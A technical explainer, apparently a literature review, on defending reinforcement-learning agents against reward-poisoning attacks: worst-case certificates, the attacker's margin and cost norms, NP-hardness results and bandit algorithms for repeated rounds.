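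Underestimating the attacker's margin slightly is as bad as underestimating it by a lot. In the one-state example, the true margin is 1, and a defender who assumes a margin of 0.99 or less gets no protection. The certificate is also wrong, since it is 8, the poisoned score of $a_4$, while the agent earns 3. In the two-state environment, where the attacker used a margin of 0.25, assuming a margin of 0.2 gives a certificate of 1.75 and a true score of 0.75.

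### What a false alarm costs

The opposite mistake happens if nobody changed the rewards and the assumed margin is at least $\hat\epsilon$. The best policy under the observed rewards is then also the best under the true ones, but the agent generally gives it up to guard against an attack that never happened.

Suppose the true rewards are 7, 8 and 7. An agent that always picks $a_4$ earns 8, whereas the equal mixture earns 22/3, so the false alarm lowers the return by 2/3. In another case, from Banihashem and colleagues, the agent sees the original rewards of 10 for $a_1$ and 9 for $a_7$. The smallest lead is again 1, so a defender with an assumed margin of 2 picks each of these two actions with probability 1/2 and earns 9.5 instead of 10.

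The preprint contains a general bound for environments where actions don't affect the next state. In these environments, the defence loses at most $\hat\epsilon$ per state, as in the known-margin case. A false alarm happens only if $\hat\epsilon\le\epsilon_{\mathcal D}$, so the total loss from a false alarm is at most $|S|\,\epsilon_{\mathcal D}$. Banihashem and colleagues therefore extend their known-margin bound on the defence's suboptimality gap by replacing its first term, $|S|\,\epsilon$, with $|S|\,\epsilon_{\mathcal D}$.

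The limit of $\hat\epsilon$ per state can fail when actions affect the next state. The next table shows four earlier examples under the assumption that their poisoned rewards were the true ones. The loss from the false alarm is the target's poisoned score minus the defence's.

| Environment | States | Smallest lead | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, seven actions | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
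| Two states, equal starting chances | 2 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Four-state chain | 4 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Two states, starting in state 1 with probability 0.9 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

In the last row, the loss is 3.4 times the smallest lead, well above the 0.18 that the bound would allow. Both the target's neighbours are tied there, and the defence has to take some poor actions to satisfy both alignment constraints. A defender can always compute this loss in advance because it depends only on the poisoned rewards and the two policies.

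### Why the rewards don't reveal an attack

The defender wants to set the assumed margin below $\hat\epsilon$ if the rewards have not been altered, and at or above $\hat\epsilon$ if they have. It knows $\hat\epsilon$ but not whether the rewards were altered.

Analyzing the rewards alone can't settle this, because the plausible set always includes the poisoned rewards. The transition probabilities don't help either, because the attack doesn't alter them.

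Exact ties might still look suspicious, because a least-cost attack gives the target policy the same lead over every neighbour it has to push down, and rewards measured on a continuous scale rarely tie by chance. But hand-written reward functions tend to use round numbers, which often tie. And if the attack involves only one tied pair, as in the four-state chain, there is no coincidence to notice. This kind of evidence depends on beliefs about where the rewards came from, which the max-min method doesn't use.

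### Choosing the assumed margin

A defender could avoid underestimating the attacker's margin by assuming it is infinite. It would then treat every table of rewards as possibly poisoned, and the certificate would hold against any least-cost attacker with Euclidean cost. But false alarms would lose more reward as the genuine lead grows. If the true rewards were 7, 107 and 7, the equal mixture would earn 40.3, so the agent would give up 66.7 to guard against an attacker with a margin of 100. With an assumed margin of 2, it would take the 107.

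The assumed margin limits how much the defender can lose to a false alarm, at least when actions don't affect the next state. But it leaves the defender unprotected against attackers with larger margins.

In the one-state example, a false alarm does much less harm than a missed attack. Defending loses 2/3 if the rewards are genuine and gains 4.33 if the true rewards are 10, 3 and 9. If these were the only two possibilities, defending would raise the expected score whenever the probability of an attack exceeded 2/15, or about 13%. Larger attacks would lower this threshold. However, the calculation needs a probability and a likely size for the attack, and the max-min approach was meant to avoid assuming either.

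An attacker who can guess the defender's assumed margin can get around the defence by using a larger one, although this requires larger changes to the rewards. In the one-state example, doubling the margin from 1 to 2 means raising $a_4$ to 8.67 and lowering $a_1$ and $a_7$ to 6.67 (provided that no other action has a reward above 6.67). The cost of the attack rises from 6.2 to only 7.0, but a defender with an assumed margin of 1.5 would then pick $a_4$ and earn 3. A defender with an assumed margin of 2 or more would still earn 7.33, because the three rewards have the same sum as before.

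Banihashem and colleagues conclude that the defender should consider how much the attacker would have to change the rewards to achieve different margins, and that a strategic attacker must in turn consider the margin the defender assumes. They leave analyzing this game to future work. Nika and colleagues later studied a version in which the defender learns its setting over repeated rounds.

### Two simulated environments

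To see how much the defence helps in practice, Banihashem and colleagues tested it in two environments from earlier research on attacks.

The navigation environment, which comes from Rakhsha and colleagues, has nine states and two actions. The reward depends only on the state. It is −2.5 in four states (including the starting state), 1 in two states and 0 in the other three. Each action moves the agent to the intended state 90% of the time and to a random state otherwise.

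Grid world is a small maze adapted from Ma and colleagues. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right, and it tries to stay put if a wall is in the way. The reward is −1 for trying to enter an ordinary cell, −10 for a grey cell and 2 for the goal. Every action at the goal is an attempt to stay there, with reward 0. The original maze had no random failures. Banihashem and colleagues made 10% of all moves end in a random state so that every policy visits every state.

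| | Navigation | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| States | 9 | 18 |
| Actions | 2 | 4 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| True score of the target policy | −0.26 | −1.75 |
| Best achievable true score | 0.45 | −0.70 |

In each environment they fixed one target policy and varied both the attacker's margin and the margin the defender assumed from 0.1 to 0.9. For every combination they computed the least-cost attack, solved the defender's problem and recorded the resulting policy's score under the true rewards.

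The defence scored significantly higher than the target whenever the assumed margin was at least as large as the attack margin. The scores appear as colour maps, with scales that extend to at least 0.3 in Navigation and −0.8 in Grid world. This suggests that the best defended agents recovered most of the loss.

Part of this pattern follows from the theorems. If the assumed margin is below the attack margin, the agent must score exactly the same as the target policy. Above the attack margin, raising the assumed margin has no effect. The theorems don't guarantee that the defence will beat the target, and in some environments it doesn't. The simulations provide evidence on this point, but only for two small environments with one target policy each, and for an attacker who behaves exactly as the defender assumes.

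Nika and colleagues reran Navigation with 20 values for each margin, from 0 to 0.95, and reported that overestimating the attack margin is suboptimal. The apparent contradiction with Theorem 5.2 arises because their defender treats the assumed margin as a guess at the exact margin, whereas Banihashem and colleagues treat it as an upper limit. Read literally, this means that a defender who guesses 0.5 when the margin is 0.1 looks for neighbours that trail by exactly 0.5, which the attack did not need to create. Using the smaller of the assumed margin and $\hat\epsilon$ avoids this problem.

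### Noise before and after the attack

The defence relies on exact ties between neighbour policies, so small errors in the rewards could be a serious problem. Banihashem and colleagues tested this by adding independent random noise to every reward, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ between 0 and 0.5. In one test they added the noise before the attack, so the attacker worked from slightly wrong rewards. In the other they added it after the attack, so the defender saw a noisy version of the altered rewards. The attack margin was 0.1, the defender assumed an infinite margin, and each result is averaged over 100 runs.

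The defence consistently scored higher than the target policy in both tests and both environments. Noise after the attack did more harm than noise before it.

If noise enters the rewards before the attack, the attacker solves its problem exactly, but for the noisy rewards. The ties in the poisoned table are intact, so the defender finds them all and its certificate holds for the noisy rewards. The agent's score under the true rewards differs from its score under the noisy ones by a weighted average of the errors, so it can fall below the certificate by at most the largest single error.

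Noise after the attack changes each neighbour's distance from the target separately. If $N$ is the table of errors, the target's lead over a tied neighbour changes from $\epsilon$ to

$$\epsilon-\langle d_{s,a},N\rangle,$$

where $d_{s,a}$ is again the neighbour's occupancy measure minus the target's. These differences are not the same for all neighbours, so leads that were equal spread out. The defender takes the smallest one for the attack margin and, with the default tolerance of 0.0001, usually finds that no other neighbour matches it.

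In the one-state example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes the rewards of $a_1$ and $a_7$ differ by about 0.14 in a typical run. They stay within 0.0001 of each other less than once in 1,000 runs. The defender therefore misses a tied pair in almost every run, as with the recording error described earlier, and earns 6.5 or 6 instead of 7.33. Both returns are still well above the 3 that the target earns, which fits the pattern in the simulations.

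Using the target policy's smallest lead over a neighbour as the margin helps under noise, because at least one neighbour always counts as tied. A defender who knew the margin was exactly 0.1 and looked for neighbours trailing by that amount would probably find none after even slight noise, and would return the target policy. With the smallest lead as the margin, noise also matters less if the attack involved only one tied pair, because that pair usually still has the smallest lead.

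Stronger noise can also make the defender misidentify the target policy. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in the one-state example, $a_1$ or $a_7$ looks better than $a_4$ about 13% of the time, and the defender then guards against the wrong attack. Banihashem and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. They attribute the lower scores to missed ties, because a defender with a wider tolerance of 0.1 did better under noise.

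In the one-state example with noise of 0.1, the wider tolerance would recognise both tied actions in about half of all runs, but it also includes pairs that the attack never tied. The attack margin in these tests was 0.1, so without noise the defender treats any neighbour that trails by up to 0.2 as tied. Each extra pair adds a constraint to the linear program, and Banihashem and colleagues note that this can lower the agent's score when there is no noise.

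The loss can be small. If one of the other four actions in the one-state example has a reward of 6.95, it counts as tied under the wider tolerance, and the agent spreads its choices over four actions instead of three. Its score drops from 7.33 to 7.24, and the certificate drops by the same amount but remains valid.

Banihashem and colleagues leave a more systematic choice of tolerance to future work. A defender who knows the noise level could first compute the standard deviation of the noise in each neighbour's lead, which is $\sigma\|d_{s,a}\|_2$ by the formula for the leads, and then choose how much disagreement between leads to accept.

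## What the defender must know about the attacker's costs

So far, the attacker has measured the size of an attack by its Euclidean length, and the defender has relied on this to infer the true rewards from the tied pairs. If the attacker uses a different measure, the plausible set changes, and the best policy may change too. The 2021 preprint considers only Euclidean cost. In the journal version, Banihashem and colleagues give the defender a class $C$ of cost functions that the attacker might be minimising, and the max-min problem becomes

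$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R,\ c\in C}\ \langle\psi^{\pi},R\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat R\in\mathcal A(c,R,\pi_\dagger,\epsilon).$$

The hypothetical opponent now picks a cost function from the class as well as the true rewards. $\mathcal A$ becomes a set because several attacks can tie for the lowest cost under some cost functions, and the attacker may use any of them.

Most of the results concern $p$-norms, which combine the changes to individual rewards into

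$$\|R'-R\|_p=\Big(\sum_{s,a}|R'(s,a)-R(s,a)|^p\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\ge 1.$$

With $p=1$ this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with $p=2$ it is the Euclidean length. As $p$ grows, the largest change counts for more, and the maximum norm ($p=\infty$) depends only on that change.

The choice of norm makes a difference in the one-state example, where the true rewards of $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$ are 10, 3 and 9 and the attacker promotes $a_4$ with a margin of 1.

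| Cost the attacker minimises | $a_1$ | $a_4$ | $a_7$ | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Euclidean length | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6.2 |
| Largest change | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Only the Euclidean attack is unique. Under the sum of absolute changes, the attacker could also raise $a_4$ to 11 and leave the other two unchanged. Under the maximum norm, it could move each of the four remaining rewards by up to 4 in either direction without increasing the largest change, as long as none ends up above 6.

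### Attackers who don't care how much they change

An attacker who can overwrite the whole reward file may find a large change as easy as a small one. The cost function is then constant, and every reward table in which the target policy leads by the margin is an optimal attack, so the defender cannot use the poisoned rewards to rule out any true rewards.

The true rewards might be the poisoned rewards minus some number $K$ in every entry. The occupancy shares of any policy sum to one, so every policy would then score $K$ less than it appears to. The opponent can make $K$ arbitrarily large, so every policy's worst-case score is minus infinity (Proposition 4.2 of the journal version). The result holds even if a constant cost is only one of the possibilities the defender considers, because the opponent can then choose it.

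### A policy that never takes the target's actions

If the attacker minimises a $p$-norm with finite $p$, the defender can guarantee a minimum score without knowing $p$, because such an attacker never raises the reward of an action that the target policy does not take.

To prove this, suppose the attacker raised the reward of a pair $(s,a)$ where $a$ is not the target's action. Restoring that reward to its true value, with the rest of the poisoned table unchanged, strictly lowers the attack's cost because one term in the sum drops to zero. The attack still works, since the target never takes $a$ in $s$ and so keeps the same score, the score of the neighbour $\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}$ falls, and no other neighbour uses the pair. The original attack therefore did not have the lowest cost, which contradicts the assumption.

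So $R(s,a)\ge\hat R(s,a)$ for every action that the target rejects. A policy that avoids the target's action in every state collects only such rewards, and therefore

$$\langle\psi^\pi,R\rangle\ \ge\ \langle\psi^\pi,\hat R\rangle .$$

This is Theorem 4.4. To find the best policy of this kind, the defender deletes the target's action from every state and plans on the poisoned rewards with the remaining actions. This is an ordinary planning problem with a deterministic solution, which can serve as a fallback.

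The fallback needs little information about the attack. The proof uses neither the margin nor the tied pairs, so the defender needs no upper bound on the margin, and small errors in the poisoned rewards can't hide information the defender needs. As long as the defender identifies the target correctly, noise lowers the guarantee by at most the largest single error. The proof also works for any other cost function where undoing one change always lowers the cost, such as the number of altered rewards.

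However, the guaranteed score can be very low. The next table compares the fallback with the defence policy in the three running examples, using the poisoned rewards from the Euclidean attacks.

| Environment | Fallback: guarantee | Fallback: true score | Defence: guarantee | Defence: true score | Target: true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, seven actions | 7 | 10 or 9 | 7.33 | 7.33 | 3 |
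| Two states | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| Four-state chain | −2.02 | −1.99 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.42 |

In the first two environments the fallback earns more than the defence, because the attacks were large and the target's actions were bad. In the chain the fallback does very badly, earning much less than the agent would have earned by following the target policy. The target always goes right, so the fallback always goes left and spends 82% of its time in $s_0$, where the reward is −2.5.

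The fallback isn't optimal, for two reasons. First, it rejects the target's action in every state, but in the chain only going left in $s_2$ is tied, and going right out of $s_0$ is good under both sets of rewards. Second, a defender who knows the cost is Euclidean can safely take the target's action some of the time, as the equal mixture does in the one-state example.

### Why the maximum norm can rule out any guarantee

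The proof for finite $p$ fails under the maximum norm because undoing a change lowers the attack's cost only if that change was the largest one. An attacker who has to change one reward by 5 can also change all the others by up to 5 without raising the cost, including the rewards of actions that the target policy does not take.

Banihashem and colleagues use this to construct a case where no policy has a guaranteed minimum (Theorem 4.3). There is one state with four actions, the margin is 1, and the poisoned rewards are $(1,0,0,0)$, so the target is $a_1$. Whatever policy the defender picks, it takes at least one of the other three actions no more than a third of the time. Suppose this is $a_2$. The true rewards could then be

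$$(1-x,\ x,\ -x,\ -x)$$

for any positive $x$. Under these rewards $a_2$ leads $a_1$ by $2x-1$, and the attacker needs $a_1$ to lead by 1, so it must shift the difference between them by $2x$. At least one of the two rewards has to change by $x$ or more. The poisoned table changes every reward by exactly $x$, so it is a cheapest attack. The policy's true score is

$$\pi(a_1)-x\,\big(1-2\,\pi(a_2)\big),$$

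which is at most $\pi(a_1)-x/3$ and falls without limit as $x$ grows. Avoiding the target doesn't help, because the attacker may also have raised $a_3$ and $a_4$.

By the same calculation, a safe policy in any one-state problem must take each tied action at least half the time, because the true rewards may be $x$ higher than the poisoned ones for that action and $x$ lower for every other action. No policy can do this with three tied actions. With two, as in the example with poisoned rewards of 7, 8 and 7, the only safe policy is to choose $a_1$ and $a_7$ with probability 1/2 each, which guarantees 7. Always choosing $a_1$, which is safe for every finite $p$, has no guarantee here.

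The problem can get worse with several states. If actions don't affect the next state, a guarantee requires the agent to spend at least half of all its time on each tied pair, so a single tied pair in a state it visits a third of the time rules out any guarantee.

The guarantee holds for every finite $p$, however large, but fails at $p=\infty$. With $p=100$, changing the true rewards $(1-x,x,-x,-x)$ to $(1,0,0,0)$ would cost the attacker only 0.7% more than changing the rewards of $a_1$ and $a_2$ alone. The guarantee for large $p$ therefore depends on the attacker caring about very small differences in cost. An attacker who minimises the largest change but leaves rewards alone when changing them serves no purpose would never raise a rejected action's reward, so the fallback would be safe again.

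### The sum of absolute changes

If the attacker's cost is the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards, every unit of change costs the same, so the attacker concentrates on the rewards where a unit has the most effect. The defender needs to find out which of the target's rewards the attacker might have raised.

For nonnegative multipliers $\lambda_{s,a}$ on the tied pairs, let $v=\sum\lambda_{s,a}\,d_{s,a}$, where $d_{s,a}$ is again the neighbour's occupancy measure minus the target's. Each entry of $v$ measures how much a unit change to the corresponding reward helps the attacker. The entry is negative if raising the reward helps and positive if lowering it helps. At an optimal attack, no entry exceeds 1 in absolute value, since otherwise changing that reward further would help the attacker more than it adds to the attack's cost. The attacker raises only rewards whose entry is −1 and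 lowers only those whose entry is 1.

A pair $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$ is therefore suspect if there are multipliers $\lambda\ge0$ such that

$$|v(s,a)|\le 1\ \text{ for all }(s,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad v(\tilde s,\tilde a)=-1 .$$

The true reward of a suspect pair may be lower than its poisoned reward by any amount, while the true reward of any other pair is at least its poisoned reward. A policy that ever takes a suspect action has no guaranteed minimum, and any other policy is guaranteed its poisoned score. Theorem G.1 states that the defender should solve

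$$\max_{\psi\ge0}\ \langle\psi,\hat R\rangle\quad\text{subject to the flow constraints and}\quad\psi(s,a)=0\ \text{for every suspect pair.}$$

Only the target's own pairs can be suspect, because the entries of $v$ for rejected actions are never negative. The defender solves at most $|S|$ small linear programs to find the suspect pairs, then plans with those actions removed. A solution always exists because the fallback avoids all the suspect pairs.

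Suppose the poisoned rewards are 7, 8 and 7 and the attacker minimises the sum. Setting the multiplier of $a_1$ to 1 and that of $a_7$ to 0 gives $a_4$ an entry of −1, so $a_4$ is suspect. The defender therefore never chooses $a_4$ and picks $a_1$ or $a_7$, which guarantees 7, compared with 22/3 under Euclidean cost. A Euclidean attacker who raises $a_4$ also lowers $a_1$ or $a_7$, so the defender can sometimes choose $a_4$ and offset the loss with the higher true rewards of the lowered actions. An attacker who minimises the sum may have changed only $a_4$, turning true rewards of $(7,\,8-t,\,7)$ into the same table, and the defender would then have no such gain to offset the loss from choosing $a_4$.

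The defence can be less cautious than this. In the four-state chain, the attack that minimizes this measure changes a single reward, raising the one for going right in $s_3$ from −0.50 to 0.68. The program correctly identifies that state and action as the only suspect pair. With that action removed, the best policy under the poisoned rewards is also the best under the true ones, so the agent earns the full 0.34, and this return is guaranteed in advance.

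In the two-state environment, the attacker lowers the reward for staying in state 2 from 3 to 0 and raises no rewards. No state-action pair is suspect, so the defender follows the target policy. The defender's certificate of 0.75 is correct, but the best policy would have earned 2.25.

Using the wrong norm can invalidate the certificate. If a defender that assumes Euclidean cost sees the altered chain with the reward of 0.68, it computes a certificate of 0.43, but its policy earns 0.03 under the true rewards.

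### Why the best guarantee can be hard to compute

For a known $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, the plausible rewards have a formula much like the Euclidean one. The true rewards are

$$R=\hat R+u_p\Big(\sum_{\text{tied }(s,a)}\alpha_{s,a}\,d_{s,a}\Big),\qquad u_p(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\,|x|^{1/(p-1)},$$

where $u_p$ acts on each entry separately and the multipliers are nonnegative. For $p=2$ the exponent is 1 and $u_p$ changes nothing. For large $p$ the exponent is close to 0, so the nonzero entries become nearly equal in size.

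A policy is safe if its true score can't fall below its poisoned score. This holds if its occupancy measure has a nonnegative product with the $u_p$ term for every choice of multipliers. Under Euclidean cost ($p = 2$), the product is a weighted sum of the multipliers, so the defender can check one tied pair at a time. For other values of $p$, multipliers that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination.

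The one-state example shows this with $p=1.5$, where the exponent is 2 and a policy is safe if

$$\pi(a_1)\,\alpha_1^2+\pi(a_7)\,\alpha_7^2\ \ge\ \pi(a_4)\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_7)^2$$

for all nonnegative $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_7$. The equal mixture passes if either multiplier is zero. If both are 1, the left side is 2/3 and the right side is 4/3, so the mixture is unsafe. The best safe policy takes $a_4$ only 20% of the time and the other two 40% each, which guarantees 7.2. For every finite $p$ from 2 upwards, the equal mixture is safe and remains the best choice.

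A single state can be solved by hand, but in larger environments the defender may have to search through combinations of many multipliers. Banihashem and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether the best worst-case score is at least the target policy's poisoned score, both when the attacker uses the maximum norm (Theorem H.1) and when the defender knows only that $p$ is finite (Theorem 4.5). Only the target policy can reach that score, because the poisoned rewards are themselves plausible, so this amounts to deciding whether the target policy is safe.

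The proof translates 3SAT into this problem. A 3SAT problem has $n$ variables, each true or false, and $m$ clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_5$". The task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. Every problem in the class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, translates efficiently into 3SAT. A fast method for deciding whether the target is safe would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

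For the maximum norm, $u_p$ reduces to signs. To test the target, the defender adds up the target's shares of time in different states, each with a plus or minus sign that depends on the multipliers. The target is unsafe if some choice of multipliers makes the total negative. The translation builds an environment in which such a choice exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

The agent starts in a state with $2n+2$ actions, the target's and $2n+1$ tied ones. Each tied action has its own multiplier. The multiplier $a_i$ stands for "$x_i$ is true", $b_i$ stands for "$x_i$ is false", and $a_0$ sets the scale. The target's action leads to one of $4n+m+1$ further states, where the agent stays. The transition probabilities of the tied actions determine how each state's sign depends on the multipliers, and those of the target's action determine the states' relative weights.

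| Number of states | Weight of each | Sign is negative if |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | $3n$ | $a_i+b_i\ge 0.9\,a_0$ |
| $n$ | $3n$ | $a_i+b_i\le 1.1\,a_0$ |
| $n$ | 1 | $a_i-b_i\ge 0.9\,a_0$ |
| $n$ | 1 | $b_i-a_i\ge 0.9\,a_0$ |
| $m$ | 1 | the multipliers for the clause's three terms add up to at least $0.95\,a_0$ |
| 1 | $6n^2+m-\tfrac12$ | never |

Suppose an assignment satisfies the formula. Let $a_0 = 1$, and for each variable let $a_i = 1$ and $b_i = 0$ if the variable is true, or $a_i = 0$ and $b_i = 1$ if it is false. The first two rows then contribute $-6n^2$, the next two cancel, and the clauses contribute $-m$. The last row brings the total to $-\tfrac12$, so the target is unsafe.

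If no assignment satisfies the formula, no choice of multipliers gives a negative total. Violating a condition in the first two rows adds $6n$, and the third and fourth rows can offset at most $2n$ of that. If all the conditions in the first two rows hold, $a_i$ and $b_i$ share about one unit of $a_0$, and splitting it between them makes both signs in the third and fourth rows positive. Every variable must therefore be clearly true or clearly false, but then at least one clause fails and makes the total positive. The full construction adds two more states to make the probabilities valid, but the agent spends too little time in them and in the starting state to change the sign of the total.

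The proof for an unknown finite $p$ uses the same environment. If the formula has a solution, the $p$-norm for a large enough $p$ is close enough to the maximum norm to make the total negative. If the formula has no solution, the total stays nonnegative for every finite $p$, though proving this takes a longer argument.

### What the hardness means in practice

A defender with an unknown finite $p$ can still have a guarantee, since the fallback is quick to compute. But because the problem is NP-hard, no efficient method is likely to find the best guarantee in every environment. The environments in the proof are artificial, and a good search program might well solve a realistic problem of moderate size. To certify a policy as safe, though, the search must be complete. Finding harmful multipliers proves the policy unsafe, but stopping early without finding any doesn't prove it safe, so a certificate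 based on an incomplete search could be false.

NP-hardness also does not establish how long the computation must take. Many researchers assumed the exponential time hypothesis, under which the time needed for 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, until AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of variables. The hypothesis would have implied that the defender's problem takes exponential time in the number of states, because the translation above produces a number of states proportional to the size of the formula.

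This removes a reason to expect exponential running times, but it doesn't give the defender a faster method. To use the new algorithms, the defender would have to translate its own problem into 3SAT, which is the reverse of the translation in the proof. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the algorithms bring no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3SAT creates too many variables. They are also useless at any realistic size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

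A defender can avoid the hard cases by narrowing down the attacker's cost function. If it is sure the cost is either Euclidean or the sum of absolute changes, it can impose the constraints for both in one linear program. In the chain after the Euclidean attack, this lowers the guarantee from 0.03 to −0.03, still far above the fallback's −2.02. The defender can also easily account for known differences in how hard individual rewards are to change. If the Euclidean cost weights each squared change, the defender only has to divide the entries of $d_{s,a}$ by those weights in the alignment constraints.

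This framework doesn't cover some attackers. In the setting of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, the attacker's cost depends on both the reward table and how often the agent takes each action. The attacker that Sasnauskas and colleagues study has no target policy, so it may raise the reward of any bad action, and the defender can't tell which actions to avoid.

The table shows what the defender can guarantee against attackers who do promote a target policy at the lowest cost, and how hard it is to find the policy with the best guarantee.

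| What the defender knows about the cost | Is there a guaranteed minimum? | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| It may be constant | Never | Nothing to find |
| Some $p$-norm, $p$ finite but unknown | Always, at least the fallback's poisoned score | NP-hard |
| Sum of absolute changes ($p=1$) | Always | Efficient, with linear programs |
| Euclidean length ($p=2$) | Always | Efficient, with one linear program |
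| Another known finite $p$ | Always | No general result |
| Largest change ($p=\infty$) | Not for some poisoned rewards | NP-hard |

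## Attackers that adapt over repeated rounds

An attacker who guesses the assumed margin can defeat the defence by choosing a larger one. But if the two sides meet repeatedly, the defender can learn from the results of earlier rounds. Nika and colleagues study this as a game over $T$ rounds in which both sides keep adjusting their parameters.

### The repeated game

The states, actions, transition probabilities and target policy stay the same throughout, but each round has new true rewards between 0 and 1. The attacker has a finite list of attack margins, and the defender has a list of $D$ assumed margins. Round $t$ goes as follows:

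1. The attacker draws a margin $\epsilon_t$ and the defender draws an assumed margin $\theta_t$. Each uses its own probabilities and doesn't see the other's draw.
2. The environment supplies the true rewards $R_t$.
3. The attacker sees $R_t$ and turns it into the poisoned rewards $\hat R_t$.
4. The defender sees $\hat R_t$ and computes a policy from it, using $\theta_t$.
5. The attacker learns the defender's policy, its assumed margin and the probabilities behind the draw. The defender learns only the true score of its own policy.
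6. Both sides update their probabilities.

Write $\rho_t(\theta)$ for the true score in round $t$ of the policy that the defence computes from $\hat R_t$ with parameter $\theta$. The defender's regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\max_\theta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t(\theta)-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t(\theta_t)\Big],$$

the amount by which it falls short of the best fixed parameter in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The benchmark is demanding, because one fixed parameter can produce a different policy in every round as the poisoned rewards change.

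Overestimating the margin does no harm after a real attack, so a defender who expected an attack in every round could always assume the largest margin on its list and would have nothing to learn. But if the attacker skips some rounds, always assuming the largest margin causes false alarms, and the best parameter depends on how frequent the attacks are and what margin they use.

### Parameters as the arms of a bandit

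The defender faces a bandit problem, like a gambler who chooses among slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine just played. Each parameter is a machine (an "arm"), and the true score is its payout. Nika and colleagues therefore use Exp3, a standard algorithm for bandits whose payouts an adversary may control, and call the result Exp3-DARP, for "defense against reward poisoning".

Every parameter starts with a weight of 1. After each round the defender updates the weights $w$ and the probabilities $\phi$:

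$$w_{t+1}(\theta)=w_t(\theta)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{D}\,\tilde\rho_t(\theta)\Big),\qquad \phi_{t+1}(\theta)=(1-\eta)\,\frac{w_{t+1}(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}w_{t+1}(\theta')}+\frac{\eta}{D}.$$

Here, if the defender used $\theta$ in round $t$, $\tilde\rho_t(\theta)$ is the score divided by the probability of having chosen $\theta$. Otherwise it is zero. Suppose the defender picks a certain parameter 10% of the time and would score 0.5 with it. The estimate is then 5 in a tenth of all rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.5. The division makes the estimates correct on average, even for parameters the defender rarely tries. The term $\eta/D$ keeps the defender trying every parameter occasionally.

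With a step size $\eta$ of order $\sqrt{D\ln D/T}$, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{TD\ln D}$. This bound holds however the attacker picks its margins, because the proof treats the scores as an arbitrary sequence. With 20 parameters and 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{TD\ln D}$ is 774, or 0.08 per round. With a million rounds, the per-round value falls to 0.008.

No method can improve on the square root of $T$ when an adversary picks the true rewards, even if the defender sees those rewards and the attacker's probabilities after every round. To prove this, Nika and colleagues use an environment with one decision between two actions, and an attack that always produces the same table, so the poisoned rewards carry no information. One action always earns 1/2 and the other earns 0 or 1 on the toss of a fair coin. Every strategy then averages 1/2 per round. After 10,000 tosses, though, the action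 that did better in hindsight is ahead of this average by about 20 in expectation, and the lead grows with $\sqrt T$. Some particular sequence of rewards must therefore cause at least that much regret. (The sentence that introduces this theorem gives the order as $T$, but the theorem and its proof give the square root.)

### Random rewards and stronger feedback

The second algorithm, OMDUCB-DARP, assumes that the true rewards are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It also needs much better feedback, since after each round the defender must see the whole true reward table and the probabilities the attacker used to draw its margin.

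With this information, the defender can replay the round for every combination of attack margin and assumed margin. For each combination, it records the loss, which is one minus the true score, and averages it over the rounds so far. It then chooses its next probabilities by combining these averages with the attacker's latest probabilities, in effect assuming that the attacker will behave much as it did in the last round. This is a form of optimistic mirror descent, a family of learning algorithms that act on a prediction of the next round and correct for errors afterwards.

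Nika and colleagues derive a regret bound that depends on how much the attacker's probabilities change between rounds. As stated, the bound also requires the defender's step size to be no larger than the attacker's. The table gives the resulting rates, without constants and logarithmic factors. The Hedge algorithm lowers an option's probability exponentially as its past losses add up. The wider class contains algorithms whose regret is small when payoffs change little between rounds.

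| Setting | Stated order of regret | $T$ = 10,000 | $T$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards, fixed attack margin | $\log T$ | 9 | 14 |
| Random rewards, attacker uses Hedge | $T^{1/4}$ | 10 | 32 |
| Random rewards, attacker from the wider class | $T^{1/3}$ | 22 | 100 |
| Adversarial rewards, any attacker (Exp3-DARP) | $T^{1/2}$ | 100 | 1,000 |

The three faster rates can't hold for every distribution of rewards. Suppose the attack is fixed and the average scores of two parameters differ by $1/\sqrt T$. Over $T$ rounds, the random variation in the observed averages is about as large as this difference, so no method can reliably tell which parameter is better. Whatever method the defender uses, it therefore loses an amount proportional to $\sqrt T$ in at least one of the two cases (the first parameter is better, or the second is).

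The mistake seems to be in a step of the proof that replaces the unknown average costs with deliberately high estimates. The expression to be bounded is a difference between the costs of two strategies, so higher estimates can lower it as well as raise it, but Nika and colleagues argue that they can only raise it. Allowing for the estimation error adds a term of order $\sqrt T$, which removes the advantage over Exp3-DARP in the worst case. The algorithm can still learn fast when one parameter is clearly better than the others.

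### Defences that use less information

Nika and colleagues show that a defender who ignores the possibly poisoned rewards and learns only from the true scores of past rounds can have linear regret. This means that its average shortfall per round doesn't shrink to zero. In their example, nobody attacks, and a coin toss in each round decides whether the true rewards of two actions are 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. An agent that uses the rewards it is shown earns 1 every round, while one that looks only at past rounds can't predict the next toss and earns 1/2 on average, so its regret over $T$ rounds is $T/2$.

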